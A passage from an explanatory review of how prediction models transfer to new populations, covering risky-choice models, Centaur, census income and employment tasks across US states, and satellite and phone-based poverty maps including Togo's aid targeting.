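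Much of the networks' remaining error of 0.0095 may be impossible to remove, because only a small number of people answered each problem. Suppose that exactly half of all people would choose the first gamble. The share observed among 16 people would have an average squared error of 0.25/16, or about 0.016, if each person always repeated the same choice, and about 0.003 if each person's five choices on a problem were independent. The networks' error lies between these two values, so they may already predict the true shares quite well.

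### What the networks found

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, asked which parts of the established theories were wrong. They used 9,831 problems, about 9,000 of them for training, and built networks that kept a theory's equation but learned the curves in it from the data. For expected utility, the network learned v, and the learned curve beat every established formula after training on a quarter of the data, or somewhat over 2,000 problems. For prospect theory, the network learned both v and w, and a fifth of the data was enough.

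These networks had little to learn because the theory fixed how prizes and probabilities combine. A network without this restriction needed more problems to train on. BEAST beat all other models when data were scarce, but the unrestricted network overtook it as the training set grew. Cumulative prospect theory beat original prospect theory on datasets the size of earlier experiments but fell slightly behind it with more problems. Decades of small studies could therefore have favoured a theory partly because it needed fewer examples.

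Peterson and colleagues also counted how often each model correctly predicted which gamble the majority would prefer.

| Model | Majority predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with learned curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |

The unrestricted network is only 3.4 percentage points better than expected utility. Most of this gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other gamble offers, which neither classic theory permits. Peterson and colleagues built a simpler model, the mixture of theories, to allow for this. It has two utility curves and two probability curves, and weights each curve according to the properties of both gambles. Its predictions were about as accurate as the unrestricted network's, and it needed fewer examples.

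In other experiments, flexible models gain less. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, compares theories by their completeness,

completeness = (E_naive − E_theory)/(E_naive − E_best).

Here E_naive is the error of a crude rule, such as valuing every gamble at its average payout, and E_best is the lowest error that any model could reach with the same features. If E_naive is 0.10, the theory's error is 0.03 and E_best is 0.01, the theory closes 78% of the gap. Liang reports that theories come close to 100% for the certainty equivalents of simple lotteries, but fall far short for choices between pairs of lotteries, including those in Peterson and colleagues' data. She considers it an open question which problems theories predict almost completely and which they don't.

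### Testing a model on a group it has not seen

The tests on choices13k used new problems, but the training and test answers came from the same pool of online workers. Andrews and colleagues tested whether models also work for other groups. They gathered certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers. Thirty of the groups came from one paper that compared 30 countries. Each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers, with an average of 2,753. Each lottery had two possible prizes, so the models' only features were the two prizes and the probability of the larger one.

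Andrews and colleagues fit a model to one group and use it, unchanged, to predict the answers of another. The error of these predictions is the transfer error. Repeating this for every ordered pair of the 44 groups gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 transfer errors. The 5th and 95th percentiles of all these errors form a forecast interval, a range that should contain the error when the model is applied to a group nobody has studied yet.

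The interval is valid if the groups are exchangeable, so that the new group is no more likely to be unusual than any of the groups already observed. Under this assumption, the interval contains the new transfer error with a probability of at least

2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1,

where n is the number of groups, r is the number used for training, and τ is the upper percentile as a fraction. With n = 44, r = 1 and τ = 0.95, this is 81%. The figure is lower than 90% because the new group could be an outlier that is not represented in any of the 1,892 errors. Larger samples within the groups would not raise the figure, but more groups would. If each of the 14 papers counts as one group, because experiments by the same team resemble each other, the guarantee drops to 65%.

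Some groups are harder to predict than others, so Andrews and colleagues also divided each transfer error by the lowest error that any of their models achieved when fitted directly to the new group. A value of 1 means the transferred model predicted as well as the best of those directly fitted models. They compared the two economic theories with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and with kernel regression, which predicts from similar lotteries in the training data.

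| Model | Average error within a group (random forest = 1) | Transfer error divided by lowest error, 81% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

When trained and tested on the same group of people, the random forest and kernel regression each predicted slightly better than both expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups. When tested on new groups, they did far worse than the theories in bad cases. The interval for kernel regression reaches 5.33, about twice the upper end for prospect theory. Expected utility has the lowest upper end, although it was the least accurate model within groups.

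The theories' advantage is that they avoid large failures. The random forest transferred better than prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, but rarely by much, and in the worst pair its error was about 33 times as large as prospect theory's. Someone with no local data would therefore have good reason to choose a theory, though someone who could check the predictions against a few local answers might still prefer the random forest.

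Exchangeability is a strong assumption because researchers run experiments where it is convenient, not in randomly chosen places. Andrews and colleagues therefore recalculated the upper ends of the intervals, allowing the new group to come from a different distribution than the observed groups. For any given limit on how much the distributions may differ, prospect theory's worst case was no worse than the random forest's.

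The comparison is also less favourable to flexible models because Andrews and colleagues used the algorithms' default settings and trained on a single group. When they trained on three groups and tuned the settings for transfer, the random forest's interval became much narrower, although the theories still did better. The study did not include neural networks or models pretrained on a theory, which might be accurate within groups and also transfer better.

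### New lotteries or new people

Groups in this data differ both in who took part and in which lotteries they valued. In a stylised example from Andrews and colleagues, the first group values the coin flip for $10 at $3. A decision tree trained on this one answer predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility fits the same answer with η = 0.42. (The paper gives 0.64, but with that value the flip would be worth only $1.46.)

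A second group values the same flip at $4. Both models predict $3, for a squared error of 1 each. A third group values a new lottery, with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, at $11. The tree still predicts $3, for a squared error of 64. Expected utility predicts $10.87, for a squared error of about 0.02. The theory helps with the new lottery because its equation connects one lottery to another, but it doesn't help with the second group because nothing in the equation indicates that these people mind risk less.

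The data from 30 countries can test this explanation because 29 of the groups valued the same 27 lotteries and the remaining group valued 23 of them. When Andrews and colleagues used only these groups, the intervals for the transfer error were indistinguishable between the theories and flexible models such as random forests. The theories therefore had no advantage under relation shift, where the people change but the lotteries stay the same. Their advantage came mainly from covariate shift, in this case lotteries unlike those in the training data.

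Another test supports this explanation. Andrews and colleagues tried to predict how much worse the random forest would transfer than prospect theory, using the lotteries in the two groups but not people's answers. Their predictions had 70% less squared error than always guessing the average. The most useful single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training lotteries, which it didn't in three groups. When the models were trained on one of these three, the random forest's predicted error was 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times when they were trained on other groups. Collecting more answers from such a group would not show how people respond to a different prize.

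Cumulative prospect theory is quite flexible for two-prize lotteries, so rigidity does not seem to explain why the theories transferred well. Liang describes a measure of how badly a model fits randomly generated patterns of behaviour, where 0 means it can fit any pattern and 1 means it does no better than a very simple baseline. Prospect theory scores 0.28. It can fit many patterns in the training lotteries, but always through a smooth formula that also covers other prizes and probabilities. Because it can fit so many patterns, its good fit to simple lotteries is weak evidence that it describes how people think.

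### Online workers and laboratory participants

These results suggest that a flexible model should do better if its training lotteries cover almost everything it will later be used to predict. The choices13k problems come close to this for gambles of their type, since Bourgin and colleagues drew them at random from a very large set. But such a dataset cannot cover a different kind of participant.

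In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Thomas, Straub and colleagues found that networks trained on choices13k mispredict the choices of participants in laboratory experiments. The clearest difference was on problems where one gamble is plainly better than the other. Laboratory participants mostly chose the better gamble, while the online workers in choices13k split more evenly between the two. The team attributed this to the online workers choosing more randomly. To test this explanation, they added a model of random choice to a network trained on laboratory data. The combined model predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on them.

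Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of attentive people choose the better gamble, but 30% of online workers pick at random. The share of online workers who choose the better gamble is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. A network trained on their choices will predict 81.5% for the laboratory too. If researchers know how common random choice is in each group, they can convert one figure into the other without learning the whole relation between gambles and choices again.

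This explanation also bears on the findings of Peterson and colleagues. Problems with a plainly inferior gamble were among those where their unrestricted network most improved on the classic theories. Their mixture of theories treats these problems separately, using a fixed probability, learned from the data, that people choose the inferior gamble. If many of these choices came from people who were not paying attention, part of the improvement reflects how online workers do paid tasks rather than how people weigh risks. The team replicated its main findings with 1,000 problems and new participants, but the replication could reveal this bias only if the new participants paid more attention than the original ones.

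### Centaur, one model for 160 experiments

Cognitive scientists built a model called Centaur to predict behaviour in any psychological experiment that researchers can describe in words, not just choices between gambles. They fine-tuned an existing language model on Psych-101, a collection of written trial-by-trial records from 160 experiments. It contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants.

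Centaur's developers report that it predicted the choices of participants outside its training data more accurately than existing cognitive models did. They also tested it on experiments that differed from the training data. Some used a familiar task with a new cover story, some changed the task's structure, and others came from areas that Psych-101 does not cover. Centaur's predictions generalized to all of these. These tests go further than those on choices13k, which kept both the task and the type of participant the same.

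One objection is that a model can often predict a choice without using any information about the task, because people tend to repeat their earlier choices. If a participant presses the same button as before in 80% of trials, a model that always predicts the previous choice is right in 80% of trials, whatever the buttons mean. A good score on trial-by-trial data should therefore be compared with the score of a model that is given the earlier choices but not the instructions. Changing the story around a task does not remove this shortcut, because people repeat their choices in the new version too.

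Another objection is that the language model's original training data may describe experiments that are absent from Psych-101. Liang points out that language models learn from the existing literature, which describes many classic experiments and their results. LifeSentence may have a similar leakage problem. Experiments designed and run after the language model's training ended would be a cleaner test.

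Centaur is also harder to interpret than the mixture of theories. Peterson and colleagues could plot their model's four curves and see, for example, that one gave losses extra weight. Centaur is a language model and has no such curves to plot, so it is harder to tell in advance where its predictions will fail.

The number of relevant examples in Psych-101 also depends on what Centaur has to predict. The dataset has more than 60,000 examples for predicting a new participant in a familiar experiment, but at most 160 for predicting behavior in a new kind of experiment, and fewer if many of the experiments are variants of the same task. For predicting people in another country, the number of examples is the number of countries the participants came from.

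## Income and employment across American states

The United States Census Bureau's American Community Survey asks the same questions in every state, so researchers can apply a model to a new population without changing the questionnaire. The survey goes to about 3.5 million households a year, and the law requires them to answer. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) turned the survey's public records into five prediction tasks, each with 10 to 21 features, including age, race and sex. The table gives accuracy, the share of people a model classifies correctly, for the whole country in 2018.

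| Task | People | Always predicting the commoner answer | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns more than $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Has public health insurance (low incomes, under 65) | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Has the same address as a year ago (ages 18 to 35) | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Has a job | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commutes for more than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

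Each task has a separate dataset for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, for a total of 255 datasets per task. The California income data cover almost 200,000 workers. Ding and colleagues believe that a well-tuned tree model comes close to the lowest error possible with these features. So if such a model is trained on California data and does much worse in another state, too little training data is unlikely to be the reason.

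A model trained in one state became more or less accurate when used in other states, and the change was unpredictable. A national model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate on 2018 data. Part of that loss may come from the fixed income threshold of $50,000, since a worker of the same age, job and schooling becomes more likely to exceed it as wages rise.

Separate models for each state classified 82.8% of people correctly, compared with 81.7% for one national model, even though each state model had far fewer examples. The national model has to fit all states at once, and the relations between people's characteristics and their outcomes differ from state to state.

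### Splitting a loss of accuracy into two parts

A model can lose accuracy in a new state because of covariate shift (a different mix of people) or relation shift (a different relationship between people's characteristics and the outcome). Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how much each contributes in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). Their collection of tests, WhyShift, uses three of the census tasks and two traffic tasks.

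An example with two groups and invented numbers illustrates the method. In the home state, 75% of workers are graduates, and the model predicts correctly for 90% of graduates and 70% of other workers. In the new state, 25% are graduates, and the model predicts correctly for 80% of them and 60% of the others. Its overall accuracy falls from 85% to 65%.

To divide these 20 points, the method constructs a population whose mix of people is between those of the two states. A group that makes up a share p of one state and q of the other gets a weight proportional to pq/(p + q). In this example the weights are equal, so half of the constructed population are graduates.

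| Mix of people | Outcomes as in | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Home state, 75% graduates | home state | 85% |
| Constructed mix, 50% graduates | home state | 80% |
| Constructed mix, 50% graduates | new state | 70% |
| New state, 25% graduates | new state | 65% |

The changed relation accounts for the 10-point fall from 80% to 70%, when the mix is held constant. The different mix accounts for the other 10 points, in the falls from 85% to 80% and from 70% to 65%, when the relation is held constant. A group that exists in only one of the states gets no weight in the constructed mix, because nobody can compare its outcomes between the two. Real people do not fall into two neat groups, so Liu and colleagues train a classifier to estimate which state a person comes from based on their features, and calculate the weights from its estimates.

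The part due to the relation is not always a mistake that a better model could avoid. Suppose that 90% of a group earn more than $50,000 at home and 60% do in the new state. Predicting "yes" for the whole group is still the best guess, but it is now right 60% of the time instead of 90%. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculate

relative regret = (error of the transferred model / lowest error of a model trained locally) − 1.

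The regret in this example is zero. If only 40% of the group earned that much in the new state, the transferred model would be wrong for 60% of the group and a local model for 40%, so the regret would be 50%.

### Which part dominates

The table shows some of the losses that Liu and colleagues report for boosted trees. They picked these cases to illustrate different kinds of shift, so the rows are not typical pairs of states.

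| Outcome | Trained on | Used on | Loss in points | Share due to the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income | California | South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Same address | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | mostly young Californians | mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

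The researchers constructed the shift between young and older Californians because they found few natural shifts in which the mix of people mattered most. This constructed shift shows that a different mix of people can worsen a model's predictions as much as applying the model to Puerto Rico.

Across all the study's tasks, 169 pairs of places or years had a loss of more than 8 points. The relation accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs, according to the results section, but the introduction gives the share dominated by the relation as 80%. Both figures support the conclusion that large losses come mostly from relation shift, but they don't describe the average move between states because they exclude every pair with a smaller loss.

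Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause most of the relation shift, as in the example of the unrecorded relatives with steady jobs. They tested this for the move from California to Puerto Rico. The model's predictions were furthest off for graduates in fields such as management, finance, law and education, where people need to communicate well. The income task had no feature for how well someone speaks English, but the census survey records it, so the team added it. Accuracy in California barely changed, from 81.7% to 81.8%. In Puerto Rico it rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, which reduced the accuracy lost in the move from 10.3 points to 2.1.

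The same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota, so a feature that helps in one place may not help in another. The reason it helped in Puerto Rico is also unclear. Most people there mainly speak Spanish, so the feature partly indicates where someone lives. A model that had learned from California that people with little English earn less would predict lower incomes for much of the island, and this could improve its accuracy even if wages there were lower for some other reason. The researchers also chose the feature after looking at Puerto Rican outcomes, and such data would not be available for an unknown place. They call the case study a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

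### Accuracy at home and away

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, some of them from the census survey. It defined "home" and "away" by geography in some tasks and by other differences, such as education, in others. In a new region, tuned boosted trees lost 1.3 points when predicting income, 2.4 for food stamps and 2.6 for voting. They also lost 1.3 points when predicting unemployment for people with a different level of education. The losses were much larger when predicting public insurance for people with a different disability status (14.5 points) and students' answers at new schools (34.5 points).

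Across all tasks and methods, models' accuracy on the population they were trained on had a correlation of 0.81 with their accuracy on other populations. Gardner and colleagues conclude that models that are more accurate on the training population are likely to be more accurate on others. WhyShift's results are less encouraging. Accuracy on the training population explained 84% of the variation in accuracy on the new population for the shift between young and older Californians, but only 19% for the shift to Puerto Rico.

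The two results are compatible because they compare different things. If one task allows an accuracy of 90% and another only 65%, nearly every method will do better on the easier task, both in the place where it was trained and elsewhere. This alone produces a strong correlation across tasks between accuracy in the two places, even if the ranking of methods within each task is random. The WhyShift figures compare models on a single task and a single pair of places, which is the comparison someone choosing a model for Puerto Rico needs.

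TableShift also tested methods designed to resist distribution shift. Some train the model to do well on the worst case among populations that resemble the training data. Others train on several places and penalise the model for behaving differently between them. No method consistently beat ordinary boosted trees. Several had a smaller accuracy gap between the training population and new ones, but mainly because they were less accurate on the training population. For example, a model that scores 76% on the training population and 74% on a new one has a smaller gap than a model that scores 80% and 75%, but it is less accurate on both. In WhyShift, too, the specialised methods brought no reliable improvement. Boosted trees and similar models were competitive in six of seven settings, although they lost as much accuracy under shift as other models.

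The benchmarks seem to disagree about the cause of the losses. In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues found larger losses where the outcome became much more or less common (a correlation of about 0.7), but no clear connection between the losses and their measure of change in the relation between predictors and outcome. However, WhyShift counts losses from a change in how common the outcome is as part of a changed relation, so a published total for the new state could correct some of the loss it attributes to that relation. The methods tested in TableShift had no information about the new population, so they could not use such a total.

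### Do causes transfer better than other features?

A popular proposal for making models transfer is to use only features that cause the outcome. According to *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust, 2026), researchers usually assume that the process that produces the outcome stays the same everywhere, while the processes that produce the features may change. Suppose a model predicts unemployment. Someone's occupation affects their risk of losing a job, whereas the number of weeks they worked last year is partly a result of having lost one. If the proposal is right, the model should ignore weeks worked, because their connection with unemployment could differ in another state.

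The theory makes this precise. Let 𝒬 be the set of all populations that could arise if someone changed the features in any way, however extreme, but left the process behind the outcome alone. The model f that uses the true causes then minimises the worst expected loss,

max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(Y, f(X))].

This holds only if the data contain every direct cause of the outcome and the new population belongs to 𝒬. Even then, the guarantee covers only the worst case, so a model that also uses other features may do better in every population encountered in practice.

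Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the proposal on 16 tasks, most of them from TableShift. They classified the features by consulting published research and a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome hardly affects it. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the outcome and features that both affect it and are affected by it. For diabetes, they classified education and past smoking as causal, but obesity as only arguably causal because insulin treatment can cause weight gain.

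| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |

In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, both in the population they were trained on and in new ones. Models with the arguably causal features came next. In seven tasks, models with only causal features mostly predicted the more common answer for everyone. Models with all features also lost significantly less accuracy in new populations than models with only causal features in seven tasks. The causal features had the smaller loss only in predicting hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the more common answer.

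Some of this was expected, since a model with four features has much less information than one with 23. The arguably causal set is a fairer test of stability because it is nearly as large as the full set in many tasks. Its loss of accuracy was indistinguishable from the full set's in 15 of the 16 tasks, so leaving out the other features did not make the models more stable.

Nastl and Hardt tested the result in several ways. Five tasks had features that are clearly consequences of the outcome, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy on new populations. Methods meant to learn stable causes from several places did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search data for causes often found none, and one of them listed weeks worked as a cause of unemployment. They also tested 500 random sets of features per task, and almost none beat the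 full set. The exceptions all came from predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where models did better in new schools without the feature for the skill being tested, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

### Replies to the result

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) object in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the features labelled causal were often the unstable ones. In the income task, place of birth and race were among the features whose relation with the outcome changed most between regions, while for many features not labelled causal this relation hardly changed. Either the labels are wrong or unrecorded causes affect the relation. In both cases the theory's assumptions fail, so the test cannot refute it.

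They also simulated a case in which the causal model wins. The outcome follows

y = a·x + s·b·r + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in the training data. With s still at 1 in the test data, the model with all features did better. When they changed s to −1, the model that used only x did better. The size of the change matters. If a and b are 1, r is a single feature, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1, the expected squared errors are as follows.

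| s in the new place | Model with x and r | Model with x only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The model with both features remains better until the effect of r has fallen to half its original size. This is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's simulations, where causal features were the better choice only under a strong shift. However, the example is about whether a feature's effect is stable. In the equation, r helps produce y just as x does, and relying on r makes predictions worse in the new place only because its coefficient changes. Relying on any other cause whose coefficient changed would make them worse in the same way.

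The two teams agree on more than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings do not contradict the theory but show that data of this kind rarely meet its assumptions. They leave it to supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where these methods help. Machlanski and colleagues reply that choosing features is only one way causal reasoning could be useful. But a researcher with data from only one state still cannot tell which relations are stable.

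Nastl and Hardt also partly explain why using every available feature works well. Under covariate shift, the best classifier for one place is the best for all. The argument extends to many relation shifts, because the most accurate prediction depends only on whether a probability is above or below 50%. If a group's chance of earning more than $50,000 falls from 80% to 65%, the best prediction is still "yes". The shift would still distort an estimate of how many people will qualify for a benefit.

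Later studies have not clearly reversed the result. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports that a model of intensive-care patients that used only causal variables transferred well, but a version that also used the other variables did even better. *CAFE* (2026) is more favourable to causal methods. It uses estimated causes to guide how it constructs new features from old ones, and it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A rival method that relied on correlations sometimes did worse in the new setting than a model with the original features. However, the estimated causes only influence which features CAFE constructs, so the study does not test whether leaving out non-causal features helps. The percentages are also weak evidence by themselves,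 because the income model that lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico still kept 87% of its accuracy, and a model that gives everyone the same answer can keep all of it.

### Repair with a few local cases

Since methods without local information helped so little, Liu and colleagues added some. They trained income models on 20,000 Californians and then added 250 people from the new state, drawn either at random or from the kinds of people whose predictions were most out of line, such as graduates in management. The targeted sample raised accuracy more.

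A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 Californians belong to the problematic group, as do 5% of people in the new state. A random sample of 250 people from the new state would include about 12 members of the group, or 1% of the group's training cases. A targeted sample would include 250, or 20%. If the model weights everyone equally, only the targeted sample has much influence on its predictions for the group. But the team found the group by comparing California with thousands of cases from the new state, so someone with only 250 local cases would have to guess which group to target.

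Local cases can also help researchers choose a model. When Liu and colleagues selected settings using Puerto Rican cases instead of Californian ones, the tree models and the methods designed for worst cases improved considerably. A small sample is also enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. With 250 local cases and an accuracy of around 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so a drop of 10 points would probably be noticeable, but a drop of 3 would not.

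*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) combines local adaptation with pretraining. A language model converts each person's census record, written as text, into a list of numbers that an ordinary prediction model uses as features. The text can include general information about the state, to make up for causes that the survey does not record. The study covers 7,650 transfers, one for each ordered pair of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each of the income, address and insurance tasks. This is a far broader test than the Puerto Rican case study, although all 51 places share a currency and a federal government.

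## Wealth maps for countries without surveys

For the census tasks, the outcomes were known in every state, so researchers could always check how much accuracy a model lost when it was applied in another state. Much of the world lacks such data. According to *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022), only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years. Researchers try to fill the gap with data that exist almost everywhere, mainly satellite images and mobile phone companies' records.

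### From surveyed villages to a map

The known outcomes come from household surveys, most often the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). Interviewers visit a sample of households in each selected village or urban neighbourhood and ask whether they own things such as a television, a car or a flush toilet. Researchers combine the answers into a wealth index and average it over the village or neighbourhood, which counts as one example however many households it contains. The African wealth maps used in *Temporal Dynamics of Development Aid in Africa* (2026) are based on interviews with about 1.2 million households, grouped into 57,195 examples.

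The features come from satellite images of the area around each village. A neural network converts the images into a list of numbers, and its last layer converts these into a wealth estimate. Once the network is trained, researchers run it on images of every populated place, including the many that no interviewer has visited.

*Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) used about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, surveyed between roughly 1990 and 2020. Each image covers a square 6.7 km wide, so images of nearby villages overlap. The team kept training and test villages more than 9.5 km apart so that the network wasn't tested on images almost identical to those it was trained on. They also pretrained part of the network on images of 300,000 other places with no wealth data, hiding three quarters of each image and training the network to reconstruct the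 hidden parts. This kind of pretraining needs no surveyed examples, only images, which are plentiful.

Phone models work the same way, but their examples are people. Researchers survey some subscribers about their wealth and, with their consent, obtain their phone records. These records contain the time, length and location of calls, but not what anyone said. Software turns each person's records into hundreds or thousands of features, such as the number of phone masts used or the average amount of credit bought. The trained model can then estimate the wealth of every other subscriber on the network.

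### How accurate the satellite maps are

Pettersson and colleagues compare their model with earlier ones. Jean and colleagues (2016) reached an R² of 0.56 with images from Google Maps. Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, reached 0.67 with free Landsat images and night-time lights. The new model reached 0.75, but the studies used different data and tests, so the increase is a poor measure of progress. Older standard networks scored between 0.65 and 0.69 on the same data as the new model, which suggests that better methods contributed at most about 0.10.

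In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) used data from 42,993 surveyed villages and neighbourhoods in 34 African countries, an average of about 1,300 per country. Their model, Tempov, had an R² of 0.64 when they trained it only on data from the country being tested. Adding the tens of thousands of examples from all the other countries did not improve the result (R² of 0.63).

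The R² of 0.75 may be higher partly because Pettersson and colleagues calculated it for all countries together. Distinguishing Egypt from Chad then raises a model's R², but doesn't help a ministry choose between villages in Chad. The same problem arises within countries. Suppose wealth has a variance of 100 across a country and a model's errors have a variance of 40, so R² is 0.60. If wealth has a variance of only 60 in urban areas, the same errors give an R² of 0.33 there. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) found in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* that such maps distinguish rich from poor less well within urban or rural areas than across a whole country.

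### Countries left out of training

A wealth map of a country without surveys has to rely on data from surveyed villages in other countries. Zheng and colleagues tested this by leaving out one country at a time and training on the others. They report accuracy as both R² and r². The second is the squared correlation between predictions and true values, which ignores errors that shift or stretch all predictions equally, while R² penalizes them. If three villages have wealth scores of 10, 20 and 30 and a model predicts 30, 40 and 50, r² is 1 but R² is −5.

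In countries left out of training, r² stayed above 0.65, compared with 0.68 for models with local training data. The predicted levels of wealth were less reliable, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge problems with calibration across borders. A transferred map can therefore show fairly well which villages are poorer than others, but not how many are below a poverty line. If the error is the same everywhere in a country, a reliable national average would correct it, but countries without surveys may not have such an average.

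The test also doesn't show which pairs of countries a model would fail to transfer between, because every model learned from many countries at once. Training on many countries should help with transfer, since it makes a model less dependent on the peculiarities of any one country.

Detailed economic data on North Korea are not readily available. *A human-machine collaborative approach measures economic development using satellite imagery* (2023) replaced survey data with people's rankings of images by how developed the places looked. The resulting map shows substantial development in the capital and in areas with state-led projects. But a model trained on such rankings learns what looks developed to the people ranking the images, and the rankings alone cannot show whether residents are better off.

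### Phone models in Rwanda and Afghanistan

In a test on one pair of countries, models that predict wealth from phone records transferred poorly. *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On, 2015) showed that phone records could predict the wealth of individual Rwandans. *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data* (Blumenstock, 2018) repeated the work with simpler features for 856 Rwandans and 1,234 Afghans. The Rwandan model had an R² of 0.33 in Rwanda, and the Afghan model did about as well in Afghanistan. When Blumenstock applied each model to the other country, the Rwandan model's R² was 0.05 and the Afghan model's was 0.07.

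Blumenstock gives an example of how the relation between phone use and wealth might change. In many countries, people call someone and hang up before the other person answers, to ask for a call back. The person called is often the richer of the two. In a country without this custom, the number of missed calls is a poor predictor of wealth, and a model that relies on it will make mistakes however many Rwandans it was trained on.

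The two samples also differed in other ways. The Rwandans answered a phone survey in 2009, when the network covered about a tenth of the population, and they came from every district. The Afghans were male heads of household in two provinces, interviewed six years later. Some of the failure may therefore be due to the period or the kind of people surveyed, not the country. The result also doesn't prove that satellite images transfer better than phone records, because Tempov was trained on data from dozens of countries and each phone model on data from only one. It seems plausible that images do transfer better, since a paved road costs money everywhere while calling habits depend on prices and customs.

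In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) studied how many people a phone model needs for training. They trained separate models in four countries, with about 2,000 features each.

| Country | People | Who they were | Correlation with true wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 528 | rural households in one province | 0.20 |
| Malawi | 5,469 | residents of the five largest cities | 0.42 |
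| Côte d'Ivoire | 773 | national sample | 0.44 |
| Togo | 4,345 | national sample | 0.59 |

Accuracy rose quickly as samples grew to 1,000 or 2,000 people, then more slowly, and was still rising beyond 4,000. The kind of sample mattered more than its size. The model for Côte d'Ivoire slightly outperformed the one for Malawi with a sample one-seventh the size, presumably because its sample was national and included both farmers and city residents. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, accuracy fell when the team used only urban or only rural people. Accuracy also depended on the outcome being predicted. Correlations for income were close to zero in the countries where the team could test it, and those for food security were at most 0.17.

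### Choosing who gets aid in Togo

Togo's government used a model based on phone data to distribute money during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers around the capital, then expanded to the 100 poorest cantons (the smallest administrative districts). The budget was enough for 29% of the people there. Togo had no register of household incomes, so Aiken, Bellue and colleagues surveyed phone subscribers in September 2020, trained a model on the answers and used it to select the poorest subscribers.

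The phone model would have selected 47% of the poorest 29% of people in the survey. Paying everyone in the poorest prefectures, a larger type of district, would have reached 39% of them, and choosing by occupation would have reached 41% at best. The model therefore beat every alternative available at the time, but it would still have missed more than half of this group. The survey was too short to measure consumption, so "poorest" here refers to a score based on a few household characteristics. That score explains about 48% of the variation in consumption.

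In a simulated national programme, where the team did have data on consumption, the phone model reached 50% of the poorest. Choosing by canton reached 48%, and giving all the aid to farm workers reached 52%. Phone data therefore had a larger advantage in the poor rural cantons than nationwide, even though phone models are less accurate in uniform populations. Uniformity hurts the alternatives more, because occupation and address do little to identify the poorest people where nearly everyone farms and every district is poor.

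When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, accuracy fell by 4% to 6%, and precision, the share of selected people who were actually poor, fell by 10% to 14%. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues note that this loss is nearly as large as the phone model's gain over choosing by district. A government that kept using an old model would therefore get almost no benefit from obtaining phone records.

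Updating the model cannot help people without phones. Only half of the rural adults in Togo's 2018–2019 survey owned a phone, and only 33% of the rural women did.

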